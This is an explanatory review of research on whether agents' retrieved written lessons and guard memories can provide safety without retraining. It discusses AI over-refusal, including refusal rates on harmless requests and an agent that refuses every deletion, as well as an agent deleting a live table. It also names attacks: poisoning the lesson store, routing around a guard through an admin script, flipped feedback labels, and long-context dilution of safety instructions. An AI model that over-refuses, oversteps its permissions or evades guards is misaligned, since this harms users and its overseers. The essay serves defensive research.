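# Can retrieved written lessons keep AI agents safe without retraining?

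## How agents store, retrieve and use written lessons

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database, that works through a task over many steps. Its actions at each step depend on its weights (the numerical parameters set during training) and its context (the text it can read at that moment). In ordinary use, the weights don't change and the context disappears when the task ends, so an agent can repeat a mistake it made in an earlier task.

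Adding an external memory to an agent is a cheaper remedy than retraining and leaves the weights unchanged. After a task, a model writes a short note, called a lesson, on what went wrong or right, and saves it in a memory called a lesson store. Before a later task, a search program looks for lessons that seem relevant and copies them into the context. Most of these designs grew out of attempts to make agents better at finishing their tasks, and researchers disagree about whether they can also keep an agent safe over long use. Some think written lessons can provide much of the safety an agent needs, others think safety has to be in the weights, and others think lessons work only if somebody tests and maintains them.

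Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up an old database. The agent finds a table with "tmp" in its name, assumes it is a leftover and deletes it. The table was still in use, and the company's order page stops working. Afterwards the agent writes the lesson "confirm with the owner before deleting a table". Several things have to go right for that lesson to prevent a second accident.

### From a mistake to a stored note

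First, the system has to judge how the episode went. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory system for web-browsing and programming agents, a language model reads the task and the record of the agent's steps, then labels the outcome a success or a failure without a correct answer to compare against. In the database example, a judge that saw only a list of removed tables and some freed disk space could easily label the clean-up a success, and the system would then store a lesson in favour of deleting things quickly.

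Next, a model writes the lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the simplest method, which it calls naive. The agent writes a free-form lesson based on the task instruction, the trajectory (the step-by-step record of what it did and observed) and the outcome, then appends the lesson to its memory. Other designs constrain the model more. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) prompts the model to write success lessons and failure lessons separately, since a botched task can contain good decisions, and allows it to write none at all. The prompt also rules out failure lessons based only on a sensible action that got an unhelpful response. Under this rule, the database agent's bad decision warrants a failure lesson, but a server crash alone would not.

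Ouyang and colleagues give each lesson a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. They add new lessons to the store without merging or pruning, and chose this simple method so that any gain would come from the lessons themselves.

### Finding the note again

Weeks later somebody asks the same agent to free up space on an analytics server. The word "table" does not occur in the request, so a keyword search for it would find nothing. Most lesson stores search by embedding instead. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

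sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖)

Here q is the new request, p is a stored text and E is the embedding model. The search program computes this number for the stored entries and returns the k entries with the highest scores, which is called "top-k retrieval". Suppose a lesson about disk quotas scores 0.78, one about analytics dashboards 0.74 and the deletion lesson 0.71. The agent sees the deletion lesson if k is 3 but not if k is 2, however good the lesson is. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) instead defines retrieval as returning every entry above a chosen similarity threshold, which may be twenty entries or none.

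Retrieval also depends on which text the program compares with the request. ReasoningBank finds past experiences that resemble the current query and retrieves the lessons attached to them. So it retrieves the deletion lesson when the new job looks like a database clean-up, however the lesson is worded.

Raising k, the number of cases retrieved, helps only up to a point. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a research agent that retrieves past cases, and varied how many it received on seven question-answering datasets. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with thirty-two. Most of the benefit came from the first case, and adding cases beyond four did nothing or did slight harm.

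The retrieved lessons are then added to the model's context. ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues, puts them in the system instruction, the text developers use to set an agent's general behaviour. The model's weights don't change. The lessons make some actions more likely, but the model may still not follow them. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank's lessons raised the share of tasks completed from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures don't measure whether the lessons prevented harm.

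### Cases, lessons and standing instructions

An agent could store the database accident in at least three forms. A raw case is a record of the request, the commands, what the agent saw and how it ended. A distilled lesson is one sentence of advice drawn from that record. A standing instruction is the same sentence placed permanently in the agent's prompt, so the model sees it on every task.

Raw cases preserve detail but are long and full of irrelevant material, and they helped less than distilled lessons in the ReasoningBank tests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a method that reuses raw trajectories reached 42.1% on WebArena, compared with 48.8% for distilled lessons. But distilling can remove important details. The lesson "Confirm with the owner before deleting a table" omits that this table was live and that its misleading name fooled the agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) keeps both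 forms. Its compiler, a model that processes finished episodes, produces a case record of the key decisions and the later events that confirm them, along with short guidelines of a sentence or two each.

A standing instruction is always in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. But it takes up room in every task and applies whether or not it fits. For example, an agent told to confirm all deletions will also ask before deleting scratch tables it created five minutes earlier. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system that revises an agent's memory, skills and prompt as it works, puts a lesson backed by evidence into retrievable memory by default. The lesson becomes a skill only if it is a reusable procedure, and it changes the prompt only if it holds for every task. An experiment that keeps a safety rule in the prompt throughout shows that a model can follow the rule, but not whether a retrieval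 system would have found it in time.

### Who reads the lesson

Many systems add a guard, a separate model or program that checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it. The guard can read lessons in place of the acting agent. In the database example, an acting agent that retrieves its lessons at the start of the job has to apply the deletion lesson dozens of steps later, when it finds a table that looks disposable. A guard searches its own store when the agent proposes the delete command, using that command as the query, and only has to decide whether to allow it.

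Much of the favourable evidence on written lessons and safety concerns guards, and it does not automatically apply to agents that must plan and act using the lessons. Guards also have a disadvantage when retrieval fails. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) use a fixed guard that reads retrieved written policies. They point out that one wrongly retrieved entry can leak private data or let an unsafe action through, whereas in a task agent it would mostly lower the quality of an answer.

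Agents and guards can also spoil each other's learning. Suppose the guard blocks the delete command and the agent finds that an administrator's script does the same thing unchecked. The lesson "use the admin script when deletion is blocked" would help the agent complete its task, but SafeCoEvo's memory-writing rules forbid it. Under those rules, no lesson may teach the agent to evade a safety mechanism or to reach a withheld action through another tool. If a call fails because of a timeout or a malformed argument, a lesson may recommend trying another valid method.

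### The case-based reasoning cycle

The practice of storing, retrieving and using lessons is older than language models. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting its solution. The first such system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) reduced the method to four steps that the field still uses: retrieve the most similar case or cases, reuse their contents to propose a solution, revise the proposal by testing and repairing it, and retain whatever is likely to help later.

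Three of these steps map easily onto the lesson loop. Retrieval is the similarity search, reuse is the frozen model acting with the lesson in its context, and retention is writing and storing a new lesson. Hatalis and colleagues apply the whole cycle to language-model agents in this way, and the model itself does the adapting.

Revision fits the simple lesson loop less well. In Aamodt and Plaza's account, revision means trying the solution out, usually in the real world, and repairing it if it fails. Their best example is CHEF, a program that planned cooking recipes. CHEF ran a recipe through an internal model of cooking, worked out why it failed, added steps to remove the cause, and stored the failure so that later plans could avoid it. The simple lesson loop includes an evaluation of the episode but no test of the lesson drawn from it. Nobody reruns the clean-up with "confirm with the owner"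 in the context to see whether the agent now asks. When a solution's results take time to appear, as with a medical treatment, Aamodt and Plaza say the case may enter the case base in the meantime but must be marked as not yet evaluated. ReasoningBank's three-part entries have no field for such a mark.

Developers of the older systems also put more work into indexing, which means choosing the features used to find a case again. Aamodt and Plaza describe a physician who is reminded of one patient by another, and add that the reminder is useful if it comes from the symptoms and not from hair colour. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, indexed its cases mainly by underlying causal states and only secondarily by observed symptoms. Embeddings spare developers this work, which is a large part of why lesson stores are now so easy to build. But the similarity that embeddings measure may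 not be the one that matters for the decision.

### A formal version

Zhou and colleagues put the cycle into mathematics. Their agent keeps a case bank M, in which each case is a triple: a state s (the situation or task), an action a (the plan the agent chose) and a reward r (whether it worked). In a new state, a retrieval policy μ picks a case c from the bank, and a language model with fixed weights chooses an action in the light of that case. The probability that the agent takes action a is then

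π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over all cases c in the bank and p is the fixed model. After acting, the agent adds the new triple to M. Strictly, Memento stores raw cases and not lessons, and in practice it retrieves several at a time, but the formula serves for lessons too.

Separating retrieval from the model's response helps show where a failure can come from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search finds the deletion lesson 80% of the time when it is needed, and that the model asks the owner 95% of the time with the lesson in view and 40% of the time without it. The agent then asks in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84% of cases. If the model always followed the lesson when it saw it, that rate would rise only to 88%, but if the search always found the lesson, it would rise to 95%. With the weights frozen, p, the model's response to a given situation and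 lesson, cannot be changed, so all improvement has to come through M, the contents of the store, or μ, the way of choosing from it.

Memento tests two versions of the retrieval rule μ, a plain similarity search and a learned one. The learned version trains a small network to estimate how likely each case is to lead to success in the current state, and retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. After five rounds on the question-answering data, it reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for plain similarity and 84.5% for the same agent with no case memory. These differences are far smaller than the one in the test of different numbers of cases. Training the network on the reward can also work against safety. If the reward counts only finished clean-ups, the network will learn to give a low estimate to a lesson that makes the agent stop and wait for a reply.

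### Two regularities

*CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) gives two tenets to explain why an old case should help with a new problem: similar problems have similar solutions, and the types of problem that an agent meets tend to recur. Leake and Wilson (1999) turned these tenets into measurable quantities in a paper for Althoff, Bergmann and Branting's *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*.

Problem-solution regularity compares two kinds of distance. Problem distance is what the system uses to search; in a modern lesson store, more similar embeddings mean a smaller distance. Real distance is how far a stored solution is from what the new problem needs, by the evaluator's standard, and the system normally has no access to it. Regularity is the fraction of the stored cases closest by problem distance that are also within a set margin of the best available by real distance, averaged over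 a sequence of new problems. If the top-ranked entry is among the most useful ones for eight requests out of ten, the regularity is 0.8.

Problem-distribution regularity is the share of new problems for which the store holds at least one case within a chosen problem distance. An agent that only cleans up databases will score higher than one that gets a different kind of job every day.

Retrieving lessons by similarity works best when similar problems have similar solutions and when problems recur. Safety problems may not meet either condition. "Delete the temporary table" and "delete the live table" are nearly the same sentence but call for opposite actions. Serious accidents are also rare, and the next one may involve a storage bucket or a payroll file instead of a table. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) shows how far two measures of similarity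 can diverge. Over 108 retrievals by a data-science agent, the mean embedding similarity was 0.882, while the mean structural similarity of the code was 0.305. Stocker takes this as a sign that the agent borrowed ideas without copying code, which may well be right. The figures come from only two competitions, and low structural overlap does not make a case useless, but they do show that a high embedding score is weak evidence about the solution.

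Leake and Wilson stress that neither regularity is guaranteed. They want developers to keep measuring both, because a system that starts with enough of each can lose them when its users, tasks or surroundings change.

### What "durably" has to mean

To keep an agent safe, a written lesson has to keep working across many tasks, including those whose wording doesn't suggest that the agent will delete anything. If an agent asks before deleting a table the day after an accidental deletion, that is very little evidence of a lasting effect. Results from question answering are somewhat encouraging. Zhou and colleagues collected cases on four datasets and improved results on three others by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

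The deletion lesson also has to remain effective as the store grows, when thousands of other lessons could fill the few places in the context. Zhou and colleagues looked for a point at which adding cases began to hurt and found none, but they had only about 3,000 training examples, and the case bank soon gained little that was new. The lesson can also become outdated. The company may move to a database that keeps deleted tables for thirty days, or the owner whom the agent is supposed to ask may leave.

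Companies also replace their models, often several times a year, and a lesson written in plain language should still be usable by the next model. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) tested something close to this with a robot arm that had to reach for a target. One unchanged store of lessons and images raised the success rates of three adapted versions of a model from 19–26% to 53–55%, and brought the unadapted base model to 48%. All four share the same base, so the result is encouraging for modest updates but weaker evidence about a switch to an unrelated model.

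Finally, the safety effect has to hold up against deliberate attacks. An attacker who can add "the owner has approved all deletions in advance" to the store could influence the agent without changing its weights. The agent must also still do its job in all of these conditions, since one that refuses every deletion would avoid repeating the accident but would be useless for cleaning up databases.

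## The view that written lessons can carry agent safety

People who think written lessons can provide much of an agent's safety start from cases where the right action depends on facts about a company that the model's developers never saw. Suppose two companies use the same agent. One lets it delete any table in a test database without asking. The other has kept customer orders in its test database for years and wants a person to approve every deletion. Training can't give the model one right answer for both companies.

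Kim and colleagues, who built the LiSA guard, argue that nobody can list every privacy norm before deployment, because norms differ between organisations and change over time. For example, one coworker may tell another whatever they need for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without authorisation. *AutoSpec* (2026), a system that learns safety rules in a logical form, adds that verifying agents' behaviour in advance is impractical because they take free-form instructions in open-ended surroundings. But agents in use produce a record of what goes wrong, which developers can use to keep the rules current.

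Such records usually contain few incidents. A user might report one blocked email in March and one leaked file in May, which is very little to train a model on but enough to write two sentences of advice. Retraining is also slow and expensive, while a new lesson can take effect on the next task. *SafeCoEvo* warns that repeated updates can also damage the model's existing abilities.

People can also read and change text. *SHE* (2026), another system that learns safety rules from an agent's past episodes, stores each rule as a separate record with its triggering condition, the action to take, a harmless exception and the identifiers of the episodes behind it. If a rule is blocking legitimate work, an administrator can look up why it exists, narrow it or delete it. Finding and deleting one unwanted behavior in a model's weights is not as simple.

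### An early version

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents an early guard of this kind. Its memory holds safety checks, short written tests to run on an action before it goes ahead. Before an agent moves a file, for example, the guard may check whether the destination already has a file of the same name, which the move would overwrite. Two copies of one model maintain the memory. One retrieves the checks for similar past actions and revises, merges or adds to them. The other deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or too restrictive, and runs the rest.

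Luo and colleagues tested the guard on Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether web agents obey safety rules. Using GPT-4o-mini, the guard scored 67.9% without memory, 70.9% with a memory built on training examples and then frozen, and 84.1% when it kept revising its checks during the test. With the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.1%. The frozen memory helped a little, but for the weaker model most of the benefit came from continued revision. The results of that revision were also unstable for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points when Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases, compared with 1.2 for Claude.

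Kim and colleagues built LiSA to fill two gaps they see in this design. A checklist can't easily separate similar cases that need opposite answers, and AGrail has no measure of how far to trust a check.

### How LiSA turns reports into rules

LiSA's guard is a small model, and users report some of its mistakes. At the end of each day, a larger model reads that day's reports and writes up to three general rules, which Kim and colleagues call broad policies. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing. One rule from the experiments, paraphrased, is that people in confidential jobs may share general or public information. The guard can use a rule based on a few reports about conference schedules, for example, to decide a later case about gardening tips.

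Broad policies fail where similar cases need opposite answers, and Kim and colleagues derive a limit on how much error such a region can hide. Let z be the group of cases that one broad policy covers, Pr(z) the share of all cases that fall in this group, and η the share of the group that the guard ought to refuse. A single answer for the whole group is wrong on whichever label is in the minority, so the most error that finer rules could remove is

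Pr(z) × min(η, 1 − η)

If the group makes up 10% of all cases and the guard should refuse 30% of those, a blanket "allow" causes errors in 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of all decisions. If the guard should refuse half of them, that rises to 5%. Finer rules don't help in a group where every case should get the same answer, so it makes sense to write them only for mixed groups.

In practice, LiSA doesn't estimate this quantity. It clusters the reported cases by embedding and writes local rules for every cluster that contains both labels, even if there is only one case of each. A fixed template produces the text by listing the features on which the two sides differ. In one cluster, people passed on the news that their friend Ben had attended a lecture. Sharing this was acceptable when the event was something like an interfaith dialogue, and unacceptable when a fringe group with radical beliefs had held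 it. That distinction is sensible, but the same rule lists a second "decisive" difference that hardly bears on privacy: Emily expressed concern, while Sarah shared her growing fears. With so few cases on each side, an accidental difference can look as important as a real one.

LiSA also rebuilds its rules every day instead of just adding new ones. A new report may show that two policies are duplicates or that one is too broad, and a store that only grew would fill with overlapping rules and depend on the order in which reports arrived. So the program regroups all the broad policies written so far, keeps the most central wording in each group and adds up the group's evidence. It then regenerates the local rules from all the reported cases. The program uses a language model only to process new reports, at an average of about 2,700 tokens each, so token use doesn't grow with the size of the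 store.

### The gate

A policy drawn from one or two reports may be wrong, and the guard might then apply it to hundreds of cases. LiSA therefore withholds each broad policy until enough evidence supports it.

For every policy, the program counts confirmations, s, and contradictions, c. The policy has an unknown reliability θ, the probability that it gives the right answer on a new case for which the guard retrieves it. Before any evidence, LiSA treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s confirmations and c contradictions, θ follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The gate takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability, and shows the policy to the guard only if the quantile is at least 0.55. When there are no contradictions, the quantile is 0.05^(1/(1+s)).

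| Confirmations | Contradictions | Raw accuracy | 5% quantile | Shown to the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

A policy with one confirmation and a policy with ten both have perfect records, but their quantiles are 0.22 and 0.76. Local rules skip the gate because they are meant to warn the guard that similar cases have had opposite outcomes. The guard sees them with their counts and is prompted to decide whether each retrieved rule applies. If no rule is available, the guard decides as it would without a memory.

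Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error of any policy that passes. With their settings, the bound is (1 − 0.55) + 0.05 = 0.5, no better than chance. But the bound is loose. Under the same assumptions, a policy with five confirmations and no contradictions has an expected error of one in seven.

A bigger problem is that a new policy's first counts come from all of that day's reports, whatever they were about. Each report whose corrected label matches the policy's recommendation counts as a confirmation. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, seven of them wrongful refusals. A new policy that permits sharing conference schedules then starts with seven confirmations and one contradiction, and passes the gate immediately, even if only one report concerned a conference. Counts added later are better evidence because they come from cases in which the guard was given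 the policy.

The gate also allows separate thresholds for policies that permit and policies that refuse, so a company worried about leaks could require more evidence before permitting anything. Kim and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.55 and don't claim to have shown that separate thresholds work.

### LiSA's results, with true and false reports

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain decisions about sharing personal information, many of them ambiguous, and AgentHarm contains requests for harmful multi-step tasks. The guard handled 50 cases a day for ten days on each privacy benchmark, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. At the end of each day, it received corrected labels only for the cases it had got wrong. The researchers then scored it on separate cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm, and repeated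 the experiment with five random seeds.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the guard is right when it gives a label) and recall (how often it gives that label when the label is correct). A perfect guard scores 1.

Apart from AGrail, the comparison included two memory methods originally built to help agents finish tasks. *Synapse* (2023) gave a computer-control agent whole past trajectories as examples. In this test, it retrieves similar past mistakes with their corrected labels. ReasoningBank, as Ouyang and colleagues designed it, learns from successes as well as failures, but here it could learn only from the reported mistakes. It therefore shows what general lessons achieve without local rules or a gate, and is not a test of the original system at full strength. These are the scores on the last day, averaged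 over the benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard:

| Method | All reports correct | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped | Loss from 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.045 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.079 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.028 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 0.025 |
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | none |

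With correct reports, LiSA closed about four-fifths of the gap between the guard without memory and a perfect score. General lessons alone did nearly as well, but false reports hurt them most. When 20% of the labels were flipped, ReasoningBank, which stores general lessons, fell slightly below Synapse, which stores cases. This is probably because a false general lesson affects many more later decisions than a false case, which misleads the guard only about similar cases.

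With correct reports, removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959, though the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.013 to 0.025. The gate mattered much more with 20% of labels flipped. The score was then 0.854 without a gate, no better than ReasoningBank's, and 0.883 with a gate based on raw accuracy. This is good evidence that a gate should weigh the amount of evidence as well as the success rate.

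The lessons came from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the improvement could come from that model's judgement being passed to the weaker one. Kim and colleagues tested this by having Flash-Lite write the lessons too. The score fell to 0.915, which still keeps about two-thirds of the gain over no memory. A company that wants the full benefit would need a stronger model to write the lessons.

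The simulated reports were easier to learn from than real ones would be. The researchers flipped each label independently, whereas real false reports tend to come in groups. A department that dislikes a restriction may complain about it every week, and the gate would count each complaint as new evidence. An attacker could do the same on purpose. LiSA also received feedback on every mistake it made in the stream. In a real company, people notice a wrongful refusal immediately because it interrupts their work, but a leaked file may go unnoticed for months. Reports would lean towards wrongful refusals, and the store would gradually fill with permissive rules.

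### Pairing prohibitions with exemptions

A guard can score well on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. To limit this over-refusal, *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) stores every prohibition with an exemption. A model writes both after reading a harmful example and the three harmless examples most similar to it. The pairs are stored in a tree, which is searched from broad kinds of risk down to specific attack patterns. A small trained network lets clearly safe requests through. For the rest, the agent's own model, with its weights frozen, reads the retrieved pairs and decides whether to allow them.

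On AgentHarm, GPT-4o without any defence refused 58.0% of harmful requests and 50.0% of harmless ones. With SafeHarbor, it refused 93.2% of harmful requests and 25.0% of harmless ones, and its score for carrying out harmless tasks rose from 44.2% to 63.6%. When Liu and colleagues put fourteen general categories of risk permanently in the prompt, GPT-4o refused every harmful request but also 88.1% of harmless ones. This shows that vague standing instructions can make a model refuse harmless requests, but it isn't a fair test of standing instructions in general, because the categories were much vaguer than SafeHarbor's rules.

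The exemptions are worth keeping because they reduce refusals of harmless requests much more than refusals of harmful ones. When Liu and colleagues removed them from a version running on the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.2% to 94.3%.

SafeHarbor also allows a fairly direct comparison between written rules and training, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the dataset they had used to build the rules. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods refused about the same share of harmful requests, but the fine-tuned model scored only 20.7% on harmless tasks, compared with 49.4% for SafeHarbor. The methods were more evenly matched on Mistral-8B, where SafeHarbor refused more harmful requests (86.9% against 82.4%) but also more harmless ones (21.0% against 2.3%). So written rules can compete with fine-tuning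 on small models, but they don't reliably beat it.

The benefit also depends on how cautious the model already is. With GPT-5, SafeHarbor raised refusals of harmful requests from 69.3% to 84.9% and refusals of harmless ones from 2.8% to 5.6%, a trade-off many companies would accept. With Qwen3-32B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.8% to 94.3%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 17.6%.

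Liu and colleagues built the store of rules from a ready-made collection of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless examples, not from an agent's own mistakes. The results support the claim that a frozen model can use written rules well, but not the claim that a few user reports are enough to write them.

### Agents that act

LiSA, AGrail and SafeHarbor are all guards, and there is less evidence about agents that have to apply lessons while they work. The best evidence comes from *SafeCoEvo*, in which the acting agent, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, worked through 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks with its weights frozen. After each task, the system used the benchmark's verdict to revise five components around the agent: its safety prompt, memories, skills and permissions, and the rules for acting on a guard's verdicts.

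Without any defence, 74.71% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. A fixed guard and a fixed first version of the five components reduced this to 28.42%, and letting the components evolve reduced it to 17.97%. Task success rose from 43.75% to 75.20%, so the agent didn't become safer by doing less. The benefit also lasted, with an unsafe rate of about 19% in the first half of the stream and 17% in the second, calculated from the published averages.

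In another version, the researchers also trained the guard's weights on the experience of the first 512 tasks, which lowered the unsafe rate in the second half of the stream by a further 7.81 percentage points. But on 300 new tasks, 200 of them from scenarios absent from the stream, the unsafe rate was 7.67% with or without that training. Training the guard on the full stream lowered the rate to 5.67%, or about six fewer unsafe tasks.

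The frozen agent became much safer and stayed safe in new scenarios, which is close to what supporters of written lessons hope for. But the five components changed together, and permissions can stop an action even if the agent ignores a lesson, so an unknown share of the improvement came from the retrieved lessons. The system also received a verdict after every task, far more feedback than a company could expect from its users.

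The same experiment shows that learned text doesn't always carry over to new tasks. *SHE* updated after each task in the same way and ended the stream with an unsafe rate of 24.06%. On the new tasks, its rate was 29.19%, worse than the 24.33% for the same agent with only a fixed guard. But *SHE* completed far more of those tasks (54.36% against 23.00%), so it may have had more opportunities for harm.

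The evidence from robots is smaller and more tentative. In *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, Zhao, Du and An (2026) gave a robot's planning system a memory of past accidents, such as a vase that broke when the robot pushed it. The system also condenses repeated accidents into general rules, such as blocking any command that pushes something fragile. When a later command was to push a glass vase, the system found a match in its memory and blocked the command, and the planner sent the robot around the vase.

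Starting from ten recorded violations, the system behaved safely in 94% of 50 scenarios, compared with 52% without a safety layer and 78% with fixed rules. It completed 97% of its tasks, compared with 89% under fixed rules. Over 200 interactions, it reduced 78 stored episodes to twelve rules. Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The difference between 94% and 78% is eight scenarios. The memory also works as a filter in front of the planner, so this study too is mostly evidence about guards.

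### Short streams and familiar cases

LiSA's longest simulation has 500 cases. Since the writing model may produce at most three broad policies a day, the store could hold at most thirty. Finding the two most relevant policies among thirty is easy, but a company that used LiSA for a year could accumulate about a thousand before merging. *SafeCoEvo*'s 1,024 tasks are a better test of endurance, but a busy company might get through that many in a week. The rules also had little chance to become outdated, because the benchmarks' norms never changed.

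A subtler problem is that the test cases may resemble the ones the guard learned from. Kim and colleagues kept all variants of a scenario on the same side of the split, so the guard couldn't score well by remembering a scenario it had already seen. But the stream and the test still came from the same benchmarks, whose questions follow their own patterns. Under one of LiSA's learned policies, the guard should look only at the information somebody is sharing, and not refuse merely because the background mentions a related secret. This is reasonable privacy advice, but it also describes one way to write a tricky benchmark question, so a guard that learned it could improve more on the test than in an office.

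Luo and colleagues tested whether AGrail's lessons carry over to material from a different source by moving its memory from web browsing to a benchmark about access to hospital records. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performance stayed the same, and with GPT-4o it fell by 5.6%. The old checks did little or no harm on the hospital benchmark, but there was no sign that they helped.

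## The view that safety has to be trained into the weights

People who want safety in the weights can accept that LiSA's written rules made a frozen guard more accurate. They would reply that the rules worked because training had already given the guard the ability to understand them and a tendency to follow them. "Confirm with the owner before deleting a table" is only text, and it protects nothing unless a model acts on it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

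1. A lesson changes an action only if the system retrieves it and the model understands and obeys it.
2. All of this depends on dispositions in the weights, meaning tendencies from training to respond to certain situations in certain ways.
3. The lesson shares the context window with text from users, tools and perhaps attackers, and only a trained disposition leads the model to give the lesson priority.
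4. So a lesson can direct a safe disposition that the model already has, but it can't supply a missing one.

This argument is reconstructed from work with narrower aims, and nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes the view that safe behaviour should come from the model itself, but argues against relying on that alone. It links the view to training on human feedback or written principles, and to proposals for making safety a goal of pretraining. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defends training directly. It argues that models now learn to imitate safe answers, and should learn to check whether their own answers are safe. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) makes the point about shared context, warning that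 an agent can lose the safety instructions at the start of its context as a conversation grows. An attacker can cause this by chatting harmlessly for a long time before making the harmful request.

### How far the argument reaches

The claim about retrieval is the weakest part. In most lesson stores a separate embedding model does the searching, and developers can replace it without touching the agent's weights. Understanding and obedience do depend on those weights. Suppose the search finds the deletion lesson a share r of the time, and the agent asks the owner with probability p₁ when it sees the lesson and p₀ when it doesn't. The lesson then raises the rate of asking by

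r × (p₁ − p₀)

If r is 0.8, p₁ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.40, the gain is 44 percentage points. If lessons don't change the model's behavior, p₁ equals p₀ and the gain is zero, however good the store is.

But the same formula shows that this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model never asks before deleting a table unless something prompts it to, so p₀ is 0. If it follows instructions well, p₁ could still be 0.95. The lesson makes the model careful even though the model has no particular caution about tables, only a general disposition to follow relevant text in its prompt. Supporters of written lessons can therefore accept that everything depends on the weights, while needing the weights only to make the model follow instructions well. The remaining disagreement is over how often that is enough when the model has no caution about a specific danger.

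Two sets of tests suggest that written lessons can't always keep agents safe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, compared prompts with and without an explicit safety warning. The warnings reduced unsafe actions for most models, but how much they helped depended on the model and the type of risk. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents with no attacker present and found that even frontier systems failed 20–31% of the time, through errors such as invented tool arguments and unjustified confidence. A written lesson about one accident is unlikely to stop an agent from guessing in other situations.

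### Suggestibility

In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Megagon Labs, an AI research group, measured how readily a model adopts advice in its context. The memory they studied is much like a lesson store. One copy of a model answers a question, and a second copy sees the correct answer and writes a critique. The critique restates the answer, explains it, and adds a general insight for similar questions. On a new question, the first copy receives the critiques of the five most similar past questions and a summary of all the critiques.

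Averaged over six models and seven datasets, this raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points compared with no memory, and by 4.6 points compared with retrieving past questions and their correct answers alone. The gains varied widely between models, and Hassell and colleagues suspected that some models were simply more willing to take advice. They defined suggestibility as

S = accuracy with a truthful critique − accuracy with a misleading critique

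To produce the misleading critiques, they gave the critic a wrong answer and told it that this was the correct one. In this test the critique is about the very question the model is answering, so it measures willingness to follow advice under ideal conditions, with no retrieval involved. These are some of the results, in per cent, on a task of sorting five items by three conditions:

| Model | No critique | Truthful critique | Misleading critique | Suggestibility |
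|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 42.0 | 94.8 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.0 | 90.4 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.8 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |

Llama 4 Scout got more than a third of the questions wrong even when the critique contained the right answer, which is good evidence that the same text can affect models very differently. More worryingly, GPT-5 could answer four-fifths of the questions unaided, but a misleading critique reduced its accuracy to about that of random guessing among the four options. A model that follows good lessons more reliably may also follow bad ones more reliably, so training for obedience alone would not make a lesson store safe. Hassell and colleagues raise this concern and leave it to future work.

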